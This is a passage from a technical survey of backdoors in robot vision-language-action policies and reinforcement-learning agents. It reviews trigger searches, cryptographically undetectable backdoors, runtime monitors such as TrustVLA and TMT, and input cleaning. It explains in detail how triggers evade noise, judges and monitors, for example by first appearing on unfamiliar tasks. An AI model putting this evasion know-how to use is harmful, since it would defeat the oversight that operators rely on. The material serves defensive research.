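In the physical-arm tests by Fu and colleagues, clean performance on the berry task did contain a warning. The backdoored π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 30 clean rollouts, and the sound policy succeeded in 26. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear only about 2% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that they differed. The block-stacking task gives almost no such evidence, because the backdoored policy failed only twice in 30 rollouts and the sound policy never failed. If the policies were equally good, both failures would fall on the backdoored side about one time in four.

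A buyer would see only the first number in each pair. Seventeen successes in 30 (57%) is compatible with a true success rate from about 39% to 73%. It isn't clear what rate to expect, because published results come from other arms, cameras and tables, and sound policies often do badly on physical robots. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues' tests on a Franka arm, the policy without a backdoor succeeded in only 29.3% of rollouts, so 57% could look respectable.

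The seller might quote a success rate, but a dishonest seller can measure that rate on the backdoored policy. If the buyer still gets a lower rate, a backdoor is a less likely explanation than many others, such as a slightly moved camera, a worn gripper or too few demonstrations. The buyer would naturally adjust the set-up or collect more data. This may raise the clean success rate and give the buyer less reason to worry, even if the trigger still works.

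Fu and colleagues had a reference policy because they trained one themselves, on 200 demonstrations per task. A buyer who could do this would have less need to buy a policy. Even with a reference, a performance gap would not be enough to show why one policy is worse, because two training runs on similar data can produce policies of different quality. In the experiment, the backdoored policy also had another round of training with 200 demonstrations that included the trigger, so part of its drop in performance could come from the extra training rather than from the trigger response.

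Reference policies would be more useful to an organisation that tests many policies. It could train a backdoor-free policy for each common robot and task, run every submitted policy in the same set-up, and investigate those that perform much worse than the reference. This would catch careless attackers, but not a backdoor that lowers clean success by a percentage point or less, as some in the previous sections appear to do.

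### What broader tests add

Benchmark designers increasingly vary layouts, objects and instructions, partly because a policy can do well in fixed scenes by memorising movements. This variation can reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger. If the trigger is a red mug, for example, moving a bowl to ten new places does not test for it.

Tests on new tasks are hard to interpret because policies often fail at tasks they were not trained for, as the backdoored OpenVLA policies did on new LIBERO suites. A tester could learn nothing about the trigger from such a failure. Success would also be uninformative unless the trigger were in the scene, and even then the trigger might not work outside the attacker's tasks, as happened with GoBA.

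Adding unfamiliar objects on purpose is more promising, because it could find the trigger in relatively few rollouts. Suppose a tester has 1,000 household objects, one of them the trigger, and runs one rollout with each on the table. A policy with a 95% success rate would fail about 50 times for ordinary reasons and once because of the trigger. The tester then repeats each failed rollout three times with the same object, which adds about 150 rollouts. If ordinary failures are independent, each has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of recurring in all three repeats, so the trigger would almost certainly be the only object to fail every time. The search would take around 1,150 rollouts, or about 19 hours at a minute each.

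That calculation depends on three favourable assumptions. The first is that the trigger is in the collection and works wherever it is placed. BadVLA's triggers worked in different parts of the image, but DropVLA's mark almost stopped working when it appeared somewhere new, so a tester would have to try several positions. A trigger that combines an object with a phrase, like BackdoorVLA's, multiplies the number of cases. With 100 candidate phrases for each of the 1,000 objects, one rollout per combination would take about 69 days.

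The second assumption, that ordinary failures don't repeat, can be false. For example, an object that blocks the camera's view of the bowl will cause the same failure every time, even without a backdoor. The tester can check for this by swapping the suspect object for another of similar size, or by running a second policy from a different source in the same scene.

The third is that the policy is good at the task. If its success rate were 60%, about 400 of the 1,000 rollouts would fail for ordinary reasons, and around 26 of those would fail three more times in a row. The tester would then have many repeated failures to investigate that no trigger had caused. Tests in unfamiliar scenes are the most likely to include a trigger, but policies also tend to fail more often in those scenes, which makes the trigger's effect harder to recognise.

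*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to guide its search for inputs that set off backdoors in agents trained by reinforcement learning, instead of going through a list of candidates. For the video games Pong and Breakout, it accepts a candidate only if painting over exactly one square of the screen changes the agent's action in some frames, and one square stands out when the results from many frames are combined. For a simulated humanoid, it looks for falls instead. According to the paper, the general approach doesn't depend on the environment, but these acceptance rules do, and the rule for falls requires specialist knowledge of the task.

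Transferring this approach to a robot arm would be difficult. A game agent chooses from a few actions, so a changed choice is easy to detect. A VLA model's movements shift slightly with almost any change to the image, so a tester would have to decide how large a shift is suspicious. A game also has a score that can reveal misbehaviour. A robot that moves a box to the side of the table, as GoBA's policies do, doesn't fall over or lose points, so someone has to decide beforehand that this counts as misbehaviour. Other methods inspect the model's weights to try to reconstruct a trigger, rather than testing the model's behaviour.

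### Backdoors that no feasible number of queries can find

Testers can search for the triggers of the backdoors described so far because those triggers are ordinary things, such as a red mug, that work for anyone who uses them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can make triggers much harder to find, at least in classifiers.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* defines a backdoor relative to an ordinary training procedure, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier that gives each input one of two labels. The attacker has two algorithms. The first trains a backdoored classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the backdoored classifier gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained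 one by only submitting inputs and reading the answers.

According to the theorem, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

The construction uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can feasibly compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The attacker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and builds the check into the classifier. The classifier gives its normal answer unless the signature is valid, in which case the check overrides that answer. In the bank's case, a customer could get a loan by changing the last few digits of the application in a way that only the dishonest company can calculate.

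The original and backdoored classifiers therefore give different outputs only on inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input would mean forging a signature, so testing can't find one, even with carefully chosen inputs. If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing the signature check, a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly not have found one that passed. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help a tester find others, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. A mug used as a trigger lacks it, since anyone who learns about the mug can use it.

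The theorem doesn't apply directly to the robot backdoors in the previous sections. It covers classifiers, which give one answer to one input, while a robot policy produces a long series of movements that change what it sees next. An extension to policies seems plausible, because a hidden check could override a movement as well as a label, but the proof doesn't include one. The signature also has to reach the model intact, and a physical object seen through a noisy camera can't easily set the exact value of each pixel, though Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance. An attacker who can alter the digital image between the camera and the model could set the pixel values directly.

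The theorem rules out any efficient procedure that can certify every classifier as free of backdoors just by running it and observing its answers. Certifying the larger and more complicated networks that control robots is unlikely to be easier.

The guarantee is weaker against someone who can read the model, because the check is part of the model and the basic construction does not hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from readers who have all the weights, but only in networks with a single hidden layer and under stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. In these constructions the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a customer who demanded proof that the company had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would also need proof that the random numbers were genuine.

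Later papers extended these results to deeper networks, each under its own conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers networks scrambled by a cryptographic technique called obfuscation, as well as language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that obfuscation is still far from practical, and that the 2024 construction requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs.

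Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even unlimited computing power isn't enough to reliably tell a backdoored network of this kind from an honest one. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, unlike attacks in which a small change to the input flips the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that they say Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in one of the 2022 constructions. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's own.

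Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, came closest to models in common use. They planted backdoors in pretrained image classifiers and proved that, under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered weights from the original weights plus a little random noise. In their experiments, though, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points from the original classifier's. Someone with the original could measure this drop, so a backdoor hidden in the weights may still show up in a comparison of clean performance.

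*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on one trigger input and almost nowhere else, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which favours the defender. A defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably sized circuit can compute. Because VLA models are so large, this negative result matters more for them than the positive one. It covers only the worst case, however, so it does not rule out catching the backdoors that people actually build, for example by monitoring the robot as it runs.

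A defender might also remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that do this using only the classifier's answers, so they work even when the backdoor is undetectable. One method removes every backdoor from a model if the correct labels nearly follow a function with a particular simple mathematical structure. More efficient methods clean up the answers only for the inputs the user cares about. The methods work because the defender knows something about the correct answer that the attacker can't change. Defenders rarely have such knowledge for robot tasks, since many different movements can put the same bowl on the same plate.

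## Detecting a trigger while the robot is running

Defenders don't need to know the trigger in advance if they monitor the policy while it runs. The attacker has to show the robot the trigger to activate the backdoor, and the monitor only has to detect the change at that moment. Most monitors proposed so far read the policy's internal activations each time it chooses a movement, so they require access to the model. They suit users who run the model on their own hardware, but not those who send camera images to a vendor and get movements back.

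A monitor's detection rate is the share of triggered rollouts it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean rollouts it flags. One alarm is enough to flag a rollout, so even a low error rate per step can produce a high false alarm rate. A monitor that fired wrongly on 0.1% of steps would flag about 26% of clean rollouts lasting 300 steps if those errors were independent.

### What a trigger changes inside the model

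The vision and language parts of a VLA model use attention weights, which set how much each image patch influences the processing of the others. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li and colleagues argue that backdoored policies stay competent because a trigger draws these weights away from the task's objects only in the deeper layers and leaves the early layers working as before.

High attention to a patch isn't suspicious by itself, because a sound policy also attends to the object it is about to pick up. Li and colleagues' defence, Bera, therefore checks whether the patch's features are unusual as well:

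s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

Here b is the patch's feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of patch features from clean, successful rollouts. The formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large only if clean features rarely vary that much in that direction. Bera treats a patch as part of a trigger if it is an outlier and among the patches that the deep layers attend to most, and then erases that patch from the image.

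The distance check contributed more to the defence than the attention check. Li and colleagues scored the defence by averaging the clean success rate with the share of triggered trials in which the attacker's behaviour did not appear. Replacing the distance check with a random choice of patches lowered the score from 87.5 to 57.5, while removing the attention check lowered it to 78.8.

Fu and colleagues' finding that a trigger makes uncertainty in the language backbone nearly uniform across the image rests on this measure, for one patch in one layer:

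EU = V / (E + 2V)

V is the number of entries in the model's vocabulary, and E is the total evidence. To compute E, the method passes the patch's internal state through the model's output layer, which gives a score for each vocabulary entry, and adds up the exponentials of those scores. The uncertainty is 0.5 when there is no evidence and approaches zero as the evidence grows.

Under the formula, a trigger can shrink the differences in uncertainty between patches. Suppose one patch has evidence V and another has 3V, so their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence at every patch by 100, the uncertainties become 0.010 and 0.003, and the gap almost vanishes. Fu and colleagues assume that a trigger multiplies the evidence at every patch by roughly the same factor. They only compare EU with its normal values and do not treat it as a calibrated probability.

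The accounts differ on where in the network attention moves to the trigger. Attention to the trigger peaked in the middle layers of Fu and colleagues' INFUSE models and was concentrated in the middle and deep layers of their BadVLA models. Some of the difference from Bera may arise because Li and colleagues studied the vision network.

The results differ more on how far a trigger moves the features. Triggered and clean features were far apart in *BadVLA* but close together in Li and colleagues' plots. *TMT* plots features from models backdoored with BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA, and the triggered inputs are shifted but still overlap with clean ones. Training probably explains part of the difference, because BadVLA's first stage directly rewards distance between triggered and clean features, while training on altered demonstrations only requires the policy to tell the two kinds of scene apart.

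Almost any outlier test will find triggered features that lie far from clean ones. If the two overlap, a monitor has to check deeper layers of the network. The internal states there must differ, because identical states would produce identical movements, but the difference can be smaller than the ordinary difference between two tasks.

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found evidence for such a difference in the video game Breakout. Their triggers blended into normal game images, and existing input-cleaning methods handled them poorly. The policy network's activations were still distinct whenever the trigger was present, however well it was concealed, so they proposed detecting it with a classifier trained only on clean game images.

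### A threshold on uncertainty

TrustVLA, which Fu and colleagues released in July 2026, reduces the uncertainty pattern to one score for each observation. The score combines five statistics. Two are the mean and the minimum uncertainty over all layers and patches. Two more are the largest evidence total in any layer and the average in the late layers, both on a logarithmic scale. The last is the spread of uncertainty across the image in the first layer. The monitor standardises each statistic q against clean rollouts:

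z = ± (q − c) / s

Here c and s are the typical value and spread of q on clean rollouts, and the sign makes larger values more suspicious. The five results add up to a score R, and the monitor flags the observation if R exceeds a threshold:

τ = high quantile of R on clean rollouts + λ × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect, and λ sets the safety margin. The statistics have equal weight because learning better weights would require triggered examples, which a user doesn't have.

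None of the five statistics directly measures how uniform the uncertainty is in the late layers, the sign that motivated the method. A strong common shift would produce low uncertainty and high evidence overall, so these serve as stand-ins. In the first-layer statistic, unusually uneven uncertainty counts as suspicious. This statistic probably helps detect BadVLA, because that attack changes the image features before the backbone processes them.

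Fu and colleagues tested the monitor on OpenVLA with 500 clean and 500 triggered rollouts per LIBERO suite. For BadVLA, the monitor flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts, and all 11 misses were on LIBERO-Goal. For INFUSE, the backdoor designed to survive a user's fine-tuning, it flagged all 2,000. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for either attack. This result is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.15%, at which a robot making 1,000 attempts a day could stop unnecessarily once or twice a day.

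The threshold depends on having enough clean data. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing small calibration sets at random from saved measurements. The monitor flagged every triggered sample, but its false alarm rate varied.

| Clean samples for calibration | False alarms, TrustVLA score | False alarms, standard outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
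| 20 | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The standard outlier test, a simple version of Mahalanobis distance, also flagged every triggered sample. With 40 clean samples it was almost as good as TrustVLA, so the internal signs of these two backdoors seem easy to detect given a moderate amount of clean data. TrustVLA's more elaborate score helps mainly when clean data is scarce. These rates are for individual measurements, so they aren't comparable with the rollout results above.

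A monitor that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar object would be useless in a kitchen. Fu and colleagues tested for this by adding a harmless white or grey patch that covered a tenth of the image. The monitor raised no alarms in 40 rollouts, and the robot completed the task every time. But all the rollouts used the same task, and a flat patch is an easier test than a table full of unfamiliar objects.

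Monitoring is fast enough to run at every step. It added 6 to 21 milliseconds to the 103 to 114 milliseconds the policy needed to choose an action on clean rollouts.

### Learning what normal processing looks like

TMT, released in October 2026, trains two small networks on clean rollouts of the suspect policy and treats their prediction errors as evidence of a trigger, rather than looking for one particular sign.

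The first network models the tokens that enter the language backbone, which are vectors that each represent an image patch or a piece of text. During training it receives clean tokens X mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise minus the tokens. When the robot is running, the network receives the tokens without noise. Because the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then −X, and the score is the size of the error:

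s = ‖X + f(X, c)‖² / (N × d)

Here f is the network's prediction, N is the number of tokens and d is the length of each. The context c is the average token from the last time the policy processed an image. On tasks that the training data covered, including c raised the detection rate for GoBA from 89.8% to 95.4% and lowered the false alarm rate from 1.6% to 0.6%.

The second network models what the backbone does to the tokens. If H_ℓ is the set of tokens at layer ℓ, the change on the way to the next layer is:

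Δ = (H_ℓ₊₁ − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

Here σ_ℓ is the usual size of the change at that layer. The network learns to predict Δ from H_ℓ, and its score is the average error on the tokens it predicts worst. This score should catch a trigger whose tokens look ordinary but are processed unusually by the backbone. TMT raises an alarm when either network's score crosses that network's threshold.

The second network can score every layer, but TMT monitors only one, chosen based on an earlier suspected backdoor activation. After training, the robot continues with familiar tasks until the token network flags a suspicious rollout. If the layer-to-layer errors are also abnormal, TMT treats the rollout as a confirmed backdoor activation and monitors the layer with the most abnormal error from then on. No person has to confirm the activation, so a false alarm that passed both checks could leave TMT monitoring the wrong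 layer.

Choosing the layer for TMT in effect uses a triggered example. Its developers state that fitting the detector requires none, but this is true only of the two networks. For detection to work, the trigger also has to appear first in a familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks, the token network alone flagged only 0.6% of triggered GoBA rollouts and 15.2% of triggered DropVLA rollouts, so an attacker who first used the trigger on an unfamiliar task would probably go unnoticed.

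### Detection on unfamiliar tasks

TMT was compared with ten other methods on OpenVLA-OFT, using three backdoors: BadVLA, which disrupts the task; GoBA, which makes the robot fetch a different object; and DropVLA, which opens the gripper. Each monitor was trained on clean rollouts from three of the ten long LIBERO tasks and tested on other tasks from the same suite. The experiment was repeated with clean rollouts from every task.

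Most of the other methods were developed for other settings and had to be adapted. STRIP, for example, was designed for image classifiers and measures how predictions change when the input is disturbed. ReDiffuser, LogpZO and FIPER score how unfamiliar a robot's observations or internal features are. Each table cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Monitor | BadVLA, new tasks | GoBA, new tasks | DropVLA, new tasks | BadVLA, all tasks | GoBA, all tasks | DropVLA, all tasks |
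|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% | 100% / 1.6% | 95.4% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.3% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 100% / 0.2% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 10.0% / 21.9% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% | 100% / 3.6% | 69.0% / 4.4% | 93.8% / 9.4% |
| LogpZO | 0% / 2.9% | 0.3% / 41.4% | 10.0% / 40.0% | 100% / 8.8% | 99.6% / 11.6% | 93.8% / 20.0% |
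| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% | 30.4% / 5.0% | 69.6% / 3.8% | 100% / 6.9% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% | 30.0% / 3.0% | 80.4% / 3.0% | 22.5% / 3.8% |

TrustVLA kept its perfect detection rate on BadVLA but nearly failed on the other two backdoors, probably because of what it measures. When the trigger appears, a BadVLA policy loses track of the scene and its uncertainty becomes uniform across patches. A GoBA policy still needs different information from different patches, because it has to find the box, grasp it and carry it away. Calibrating on every task barely changed the detection rate for GoBA, which suggests that the problem is the score rather than its calibration.

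The false alarms seem to have a second cause. A threshold based on three tasks may be low enough to flag clean rollouts of a fourth, and TrustVLA's false alarm rate on the GoBA model fell from 50.9% to 22.2% when the calibration data covered every task. This doesn't explain the remaining false alarms, or why the rate on the BadVLA model was only 0.6% on new tasks.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) helps show whether a different threshold would have worked. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. TrustVLA's AUC for GoBA on new tasks was 0.268, so clean rollouts usually scored higher than triggered ones. STRIP flagged only 4.0% of triggered rollouts but had an AUC of 0.940, so its score separated the two groups well but its threshold was far too high. A user with only clean rollouts from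 three tasks could not have known that the threshold was too high.

Several methods improved greatly when the clean data covered every task. For instance, LogpZO's detection rate for GoBA rose from 0.3% to 99.6%, though it also raised false alarms in 11.6% of clean rollouts. A factory robot with a fixed list of jobs should therefore be much easier to monitor than a household robot that gets new instructions every day.

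TMT's lead on new tasks should be discounted somewhat because its developers ran the comparison themselves. They describe it as post hoc, so they settled at least part of the analysis after they had earlier results. They also decided how to adapt the other methods, and used only one component of FIPER, which normally requires two signals to be abnormal at once. TMT's layer choice drew on an earlier incident that the other methods don't appear to have had access to.

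The gap was also narrower on other models. Against GoBA on π0.5, TMT flagged 87.7% of triggered rollouts with no false alarms, while FIPER flagged 86.7% with 8.0% false alarms. On VLA-Adapter, TMT flagged 83.3% and ReDiffuser 79.7%, both with few false alarms. Neither competitor was reliable across models, since FIPER had flagged only 5.1% on OpenVLA-OFT.

In a small test, TrustVLA flagged all 100 triggered rollouts from two BadVLA models that Fu and colleagues had trained to evade it. But they don't claim that it withstands attackers who imitate normal uncertainty and hide the trigger's location.

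### Monitors built for ordinary failures

Robots often fail even without backdoors, so researchers have built general failure detectors for VLA models. A detector that predicts any failure should also catch a backdoor that causes one.

*SAFE* (2025) learns from the VLA model's internal features in successful and failed rollouts, and outputs a single number for the likelihood of failure. The paper reports that these features contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks, and it tests the detector on tasks the detector was not trained on. To balance accuracy against speed, it uses conformal prediction, which sets an alarm threshold from held-out rollouts so that errors stay below a chosen rate, provided that new rollouts resemble the held-out ones.

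*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the model's last-layer features are from those for the training data, and checks whether successive predictions agree. These predictions can be compared because many VLA models predict several movements at once, so consecutive predictions overlap in time.

The detector VLA-TuG, from *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), also predicts what kind of failure is coming, which could help the robot correct it. It sets limits on the rates of both missed failures and false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, those limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods.

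A BadVLA rollout should be fairly easy for such detectors to catch because the movements are abnormal and the task fails. GoBA is harder because the arm smoothly completes a task it learned from demonstrations, and its successive predictions probably agree. This fits ReDiffuser's results on new tasks, where it flagged every BadVLA rollout but only 15.1% of GoBA rollouts. TMT's comparison doesn't include SAFE, VLA-FAIL or VLA-TuG, so it doesn't show how well they would detect backdoors. Their limits on missed failures might also not hold for backdoors, since a failure caused by a trigger may look different from the failures used for calibration.

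*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* similarly points out that a common workshop object used as a trigger doesn't make a scene look abnormal, so monitors that track whether the scene still looks normal can miss it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built a monitor that checks the background instead. It uses clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the image matter for the task, then looks for other areas where the policy's attention is concentrated. They acknowledge that it could miss a trigger on a task object or on the arm, and that it doesn't cover trigger phrases in the instruction.

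### Alarms that come too late or too often

Delay is the number of policy queries between the trigger's appearance and the first alarm. On new tasks, TMT flagged BadVLA at the first query and GoBA after an average of 0.28 queries. Either delay would leave time to stop the arm, because a BadVLA policy drifts off course gradually and a GoBA policy has to reach the box first.

For DropVLA the average was 5.68 queries, which is probably too late. In the original tests, the attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger, so the robot would usually have dropped what it was holding before the alarm. The alarm could still prevent further damage, but not the first drop, which could be dangerous if the object is a knife. These averages also leave out the rollouts that TMT missed.

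Methods that depend on a trigger's visible consequences can take much longer to detect it. When the clean data covered every task, TMT and FIPER both flagged every DropVLA rollout, but on average TMT took 2.43 queries and FIPER took 35.64.

Most alarms will be false if triggers are rare. If a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, a monitor that always catches it but has a false alarm rate of 0.57% would raise about 57 false alarms for each real one, and operators might soon start to ignore it. TMT's false alarm rate for GoBA on new tasks is 8.57%, which would mean about 857 false alarms over the same 10,000 rollouts.

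An alarm is more useful than a failure in an ordinary test because it points to a particular scene. An operator could rebuild that scene and rerun the task, removing one unfamiliar object at a time. If removing a certain mug stops both the alarm and the misbehaviour, that mug is probably the trigger.

### Tests on physical arms

The TMT evaluation also included a WidowX AI arm running a π0.5 policy backdoored with GoBA. The monitors were trained on clean rollouts of two tasks and tested on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. In one demonstration, the robot was told to put a carrot in a pot, but with an aubergine on the table as the trigger, it picked up a knife and moved it to the centre of the workspace.

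TMT flagged every triggered rollout and no clean ones. If the test included 60 clean rollouts, which is consistent with the published percentages, TMT's true false alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. TrustVLA flagged none of the triggered rollouts and 8.3% of the clean ones, so its weakness on GoBA also appeared outside the simulator.

A much simpler method, random network distillation, matched TMT's perfect score. It trains a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on clean data, and the copying error grows when the input is unfamiliar. Its only input here was the robot's own state, without images or the policy's internal layers, so the attacker's movements in this test must have been easy to tell from normal ones. The physical test is therefore weak evidence that TMT's added complexity is needed, although random network distillation had flagged just 0.6% of GoBA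 rollouts on new tasks in the simulator.

This test left out STRIP and another adapted method because they run the policy several times for each image, which took too long for the robot. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues measured how monitoring affects production speed. With their system, which also cleans suspicious regions out of the image, a robot completed 32 task cycles in ten minutes using a desktop graphics card, compared with 31 without it. Using a small onboard computer, it completed 29 cycles with the system and 32 without. A single ten-minute run is too short to measure a small slowdown precisely, but it shows that production can continue while every image is checked.

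### Monitoring action probabilities in reinforcement learning

Some policies trained by reinforcement learning choose from a short list of actions and give a probability for each. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, use only these probabilities. They calculate how far the policy has drifted from its normal behaviour at step t:

drift = ½ Σₖ ((pₜₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²

Here pₜₖ is the probability of action k at that step, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

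BehaviorGuard scores the whole run, since one odd step isn't enough for an alarm. It averages the drift over the run, measures the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean runs, then standardises and combines the two figures. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so by design it would flag about 5% of clean runs. The AUC was above 0.90 in each of four Atari games.

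Yu and colleagues also found that backdoored policies drift a little even without the trigger, and they argue that a policy has to bias its action probabilities to make the backdoor reliable. If that is generally true, a tester could find these backdoors before deployment without encountering the trigger. But the tester would need baseline statistics from a policy without a backdoor, because statistics from the suspect policy would already include the drift.

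Whether a backdoor makes drift scores more or less scattered also depends on the setting. In Atari games, backdoored policies had more scattered scores than clean ones. In a competitive wrestling game, clean policies' scores varied widely because their opponents did, while the backdoored policy's scores were unusually concentrated. Yu and colleagues therefore needed different versions of the detector for single-agent and multi-agent games.

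BehaviorGuard also intervenes during a run. After five suspicious steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action about half the time with the most common action at that step in clean runs. In Breakout, the undefended policy averaged 445.3 points without the trigger and 33.1 with it. BehaviorGuard raised the score with the trigger to 517.8. Calibrating it and running 1,000 games took 35 minutes. SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy, took 6.75 hours but reached a higher score of 570.9 with the trigger.

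A robot arm would need a different correction because the replacement action depends only on the step number. That may work in an Atari game, but an arm that replayed its usual fortieth movement would reach for the bowl's normal position even if the bowl had moved. Many VLA models also produce continuous movements, so there is no short list of probabilities to monitor. Yu and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work, along with recalibration when conditions change and attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

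## Cleaning the robot's inputs before the policy acts

An alarm lets an operator stop the robot, but the job remains undone. Removing the trigger from the camera image or the instruction before the policy receives it would let the robot carry on. This leaves the model unchanged, which suits users who lack the resources to retrain a large network. The main difficulty is that users don't know what to remove.

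### Changing the whole image

The simplest approach is to alter every image slightly in the hope of disrupting the trigger. Zhou, Tie and colleagues tried this on their backdoored OpenVLA with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a small random amount. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, with the attack success rate (ASR) measured against a sound baseline.

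| Treatment | Clean success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| Moderate compression | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Heaviest compression | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| Moderate noise | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| Heaviest noise | 91.3% | 94.1% |

The heaviest noise lowered the score by almost 5 points by making the robot worse at its ordinary tasks, without weakening the trigger. The score fell furthest on LIBERO-Object, where the reported 88.2% is again just the backdoored policy's clean success rate divided by its baseline's (86.7/98.3), so every triggered rollout still failed.

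Fu and colleagues repeated the heaviest compression and noise tests on policies backdoored with BadVLA and with INFUSE, the attack designed to survive a user's fine-tuning. In 8,000 triggered rollouts, the robot never completed the task. The noise also lowered the BadVLA policy's clean success rate on the ten long tasks from 94.0% to 85.0%.

The trigger survives because the backdoor doesn't depend on exact pixel values. Stage I of BadVLA trains the perception module to produce very different features whenever the trigger is in view, and that module can recognise objects in poor-quality images. OpenVLA splits a 224-by-224 image into a 16-by-16 grid, so each patch covers 196 pixels. If the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.08, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the noise in a patch's average brightness is only 0.08/√196, or about 0.006, which is far less than the change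 caused by a red mug on a pale table.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the attack relies on abstract shifts in the model's representation, which superficial damage to the image doesn't undo. Stronger damage wouldn't help much either, because anything that hid the mug would probably also hide the bowl, which the policy has to see in order to pick it up.

### Filtering the instruction

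Li, Zhao and colleagues tested image and text defences against BackdoorVLA, their targeted attack, which is triggered by an object in the scene combined with an out-of-place word in the instruction. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered rollouts in which the robot carries out the attacker's whole sequence of actions. The figures are for OpenVLA, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

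| Defence | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 75.35% |
| Random smoothing | 75.63% |
| SmoothLLM | 75.63% |
| Language-model judge | 54.67% |
| Protective prompt | 0% |
| Random smoothing and SmoothLLM | 77.50% |
| Random smoothing and judge | 55.95% |
| Random smoothing and protective prompt | 0% |

Random smoothing adds noise to the images, and it did no better against this attack than noise did against BadVLA. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the text, was developed for chatbots, where some attacks rely on character strings that stop working when a few characters change. Most results for the two methods are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 rollouts per suite, so the small differences from the undefended policy can't be distinguished from chance.

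The protective prompt is a one-sentence instruction to perform only normal tasks, placed before the user's instruction. It stopped the attack completely, but it also reduced success on clean tasks to 0%. A VLA model learns to connect short task descriptions with movements and probably can't act on a general rule about its own behaviour, so the extra sentence just makes the instruction unfamiliar.

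The judge is a separate language model, DeepSeek-Chat, that reads each instruction and decides whether it contains a trigger. It stopped about a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks overall but none on the ten long tasks, even though the trigger word was out of place in the instruction. A natural word would be even harder to detect, such as "carefully", the text part of the trigger in *TMT*'s tests of DropVLA, the attack that opens the gripper.

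For a robot with a fixed list of jobs, a simpler defense is to have the operator pick a job from a menu and always send the policy the same wording for that job. An attacker's phrase could then reach the policy only if it was already in that wording. This wouldn't work for a household robot that takes requests in the user's own words, and it wouldn't stop triggers in the camera image.

### Bera: erasing and redrawing suspicious patches

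Cleaning the whole image fails because it treats the trigger and the task alike, so later methods try to find and remove only the trigger. Bera, by Li, Fu and colleagues, erases image patches that have unusual features and attract strong attention in the deep layers.

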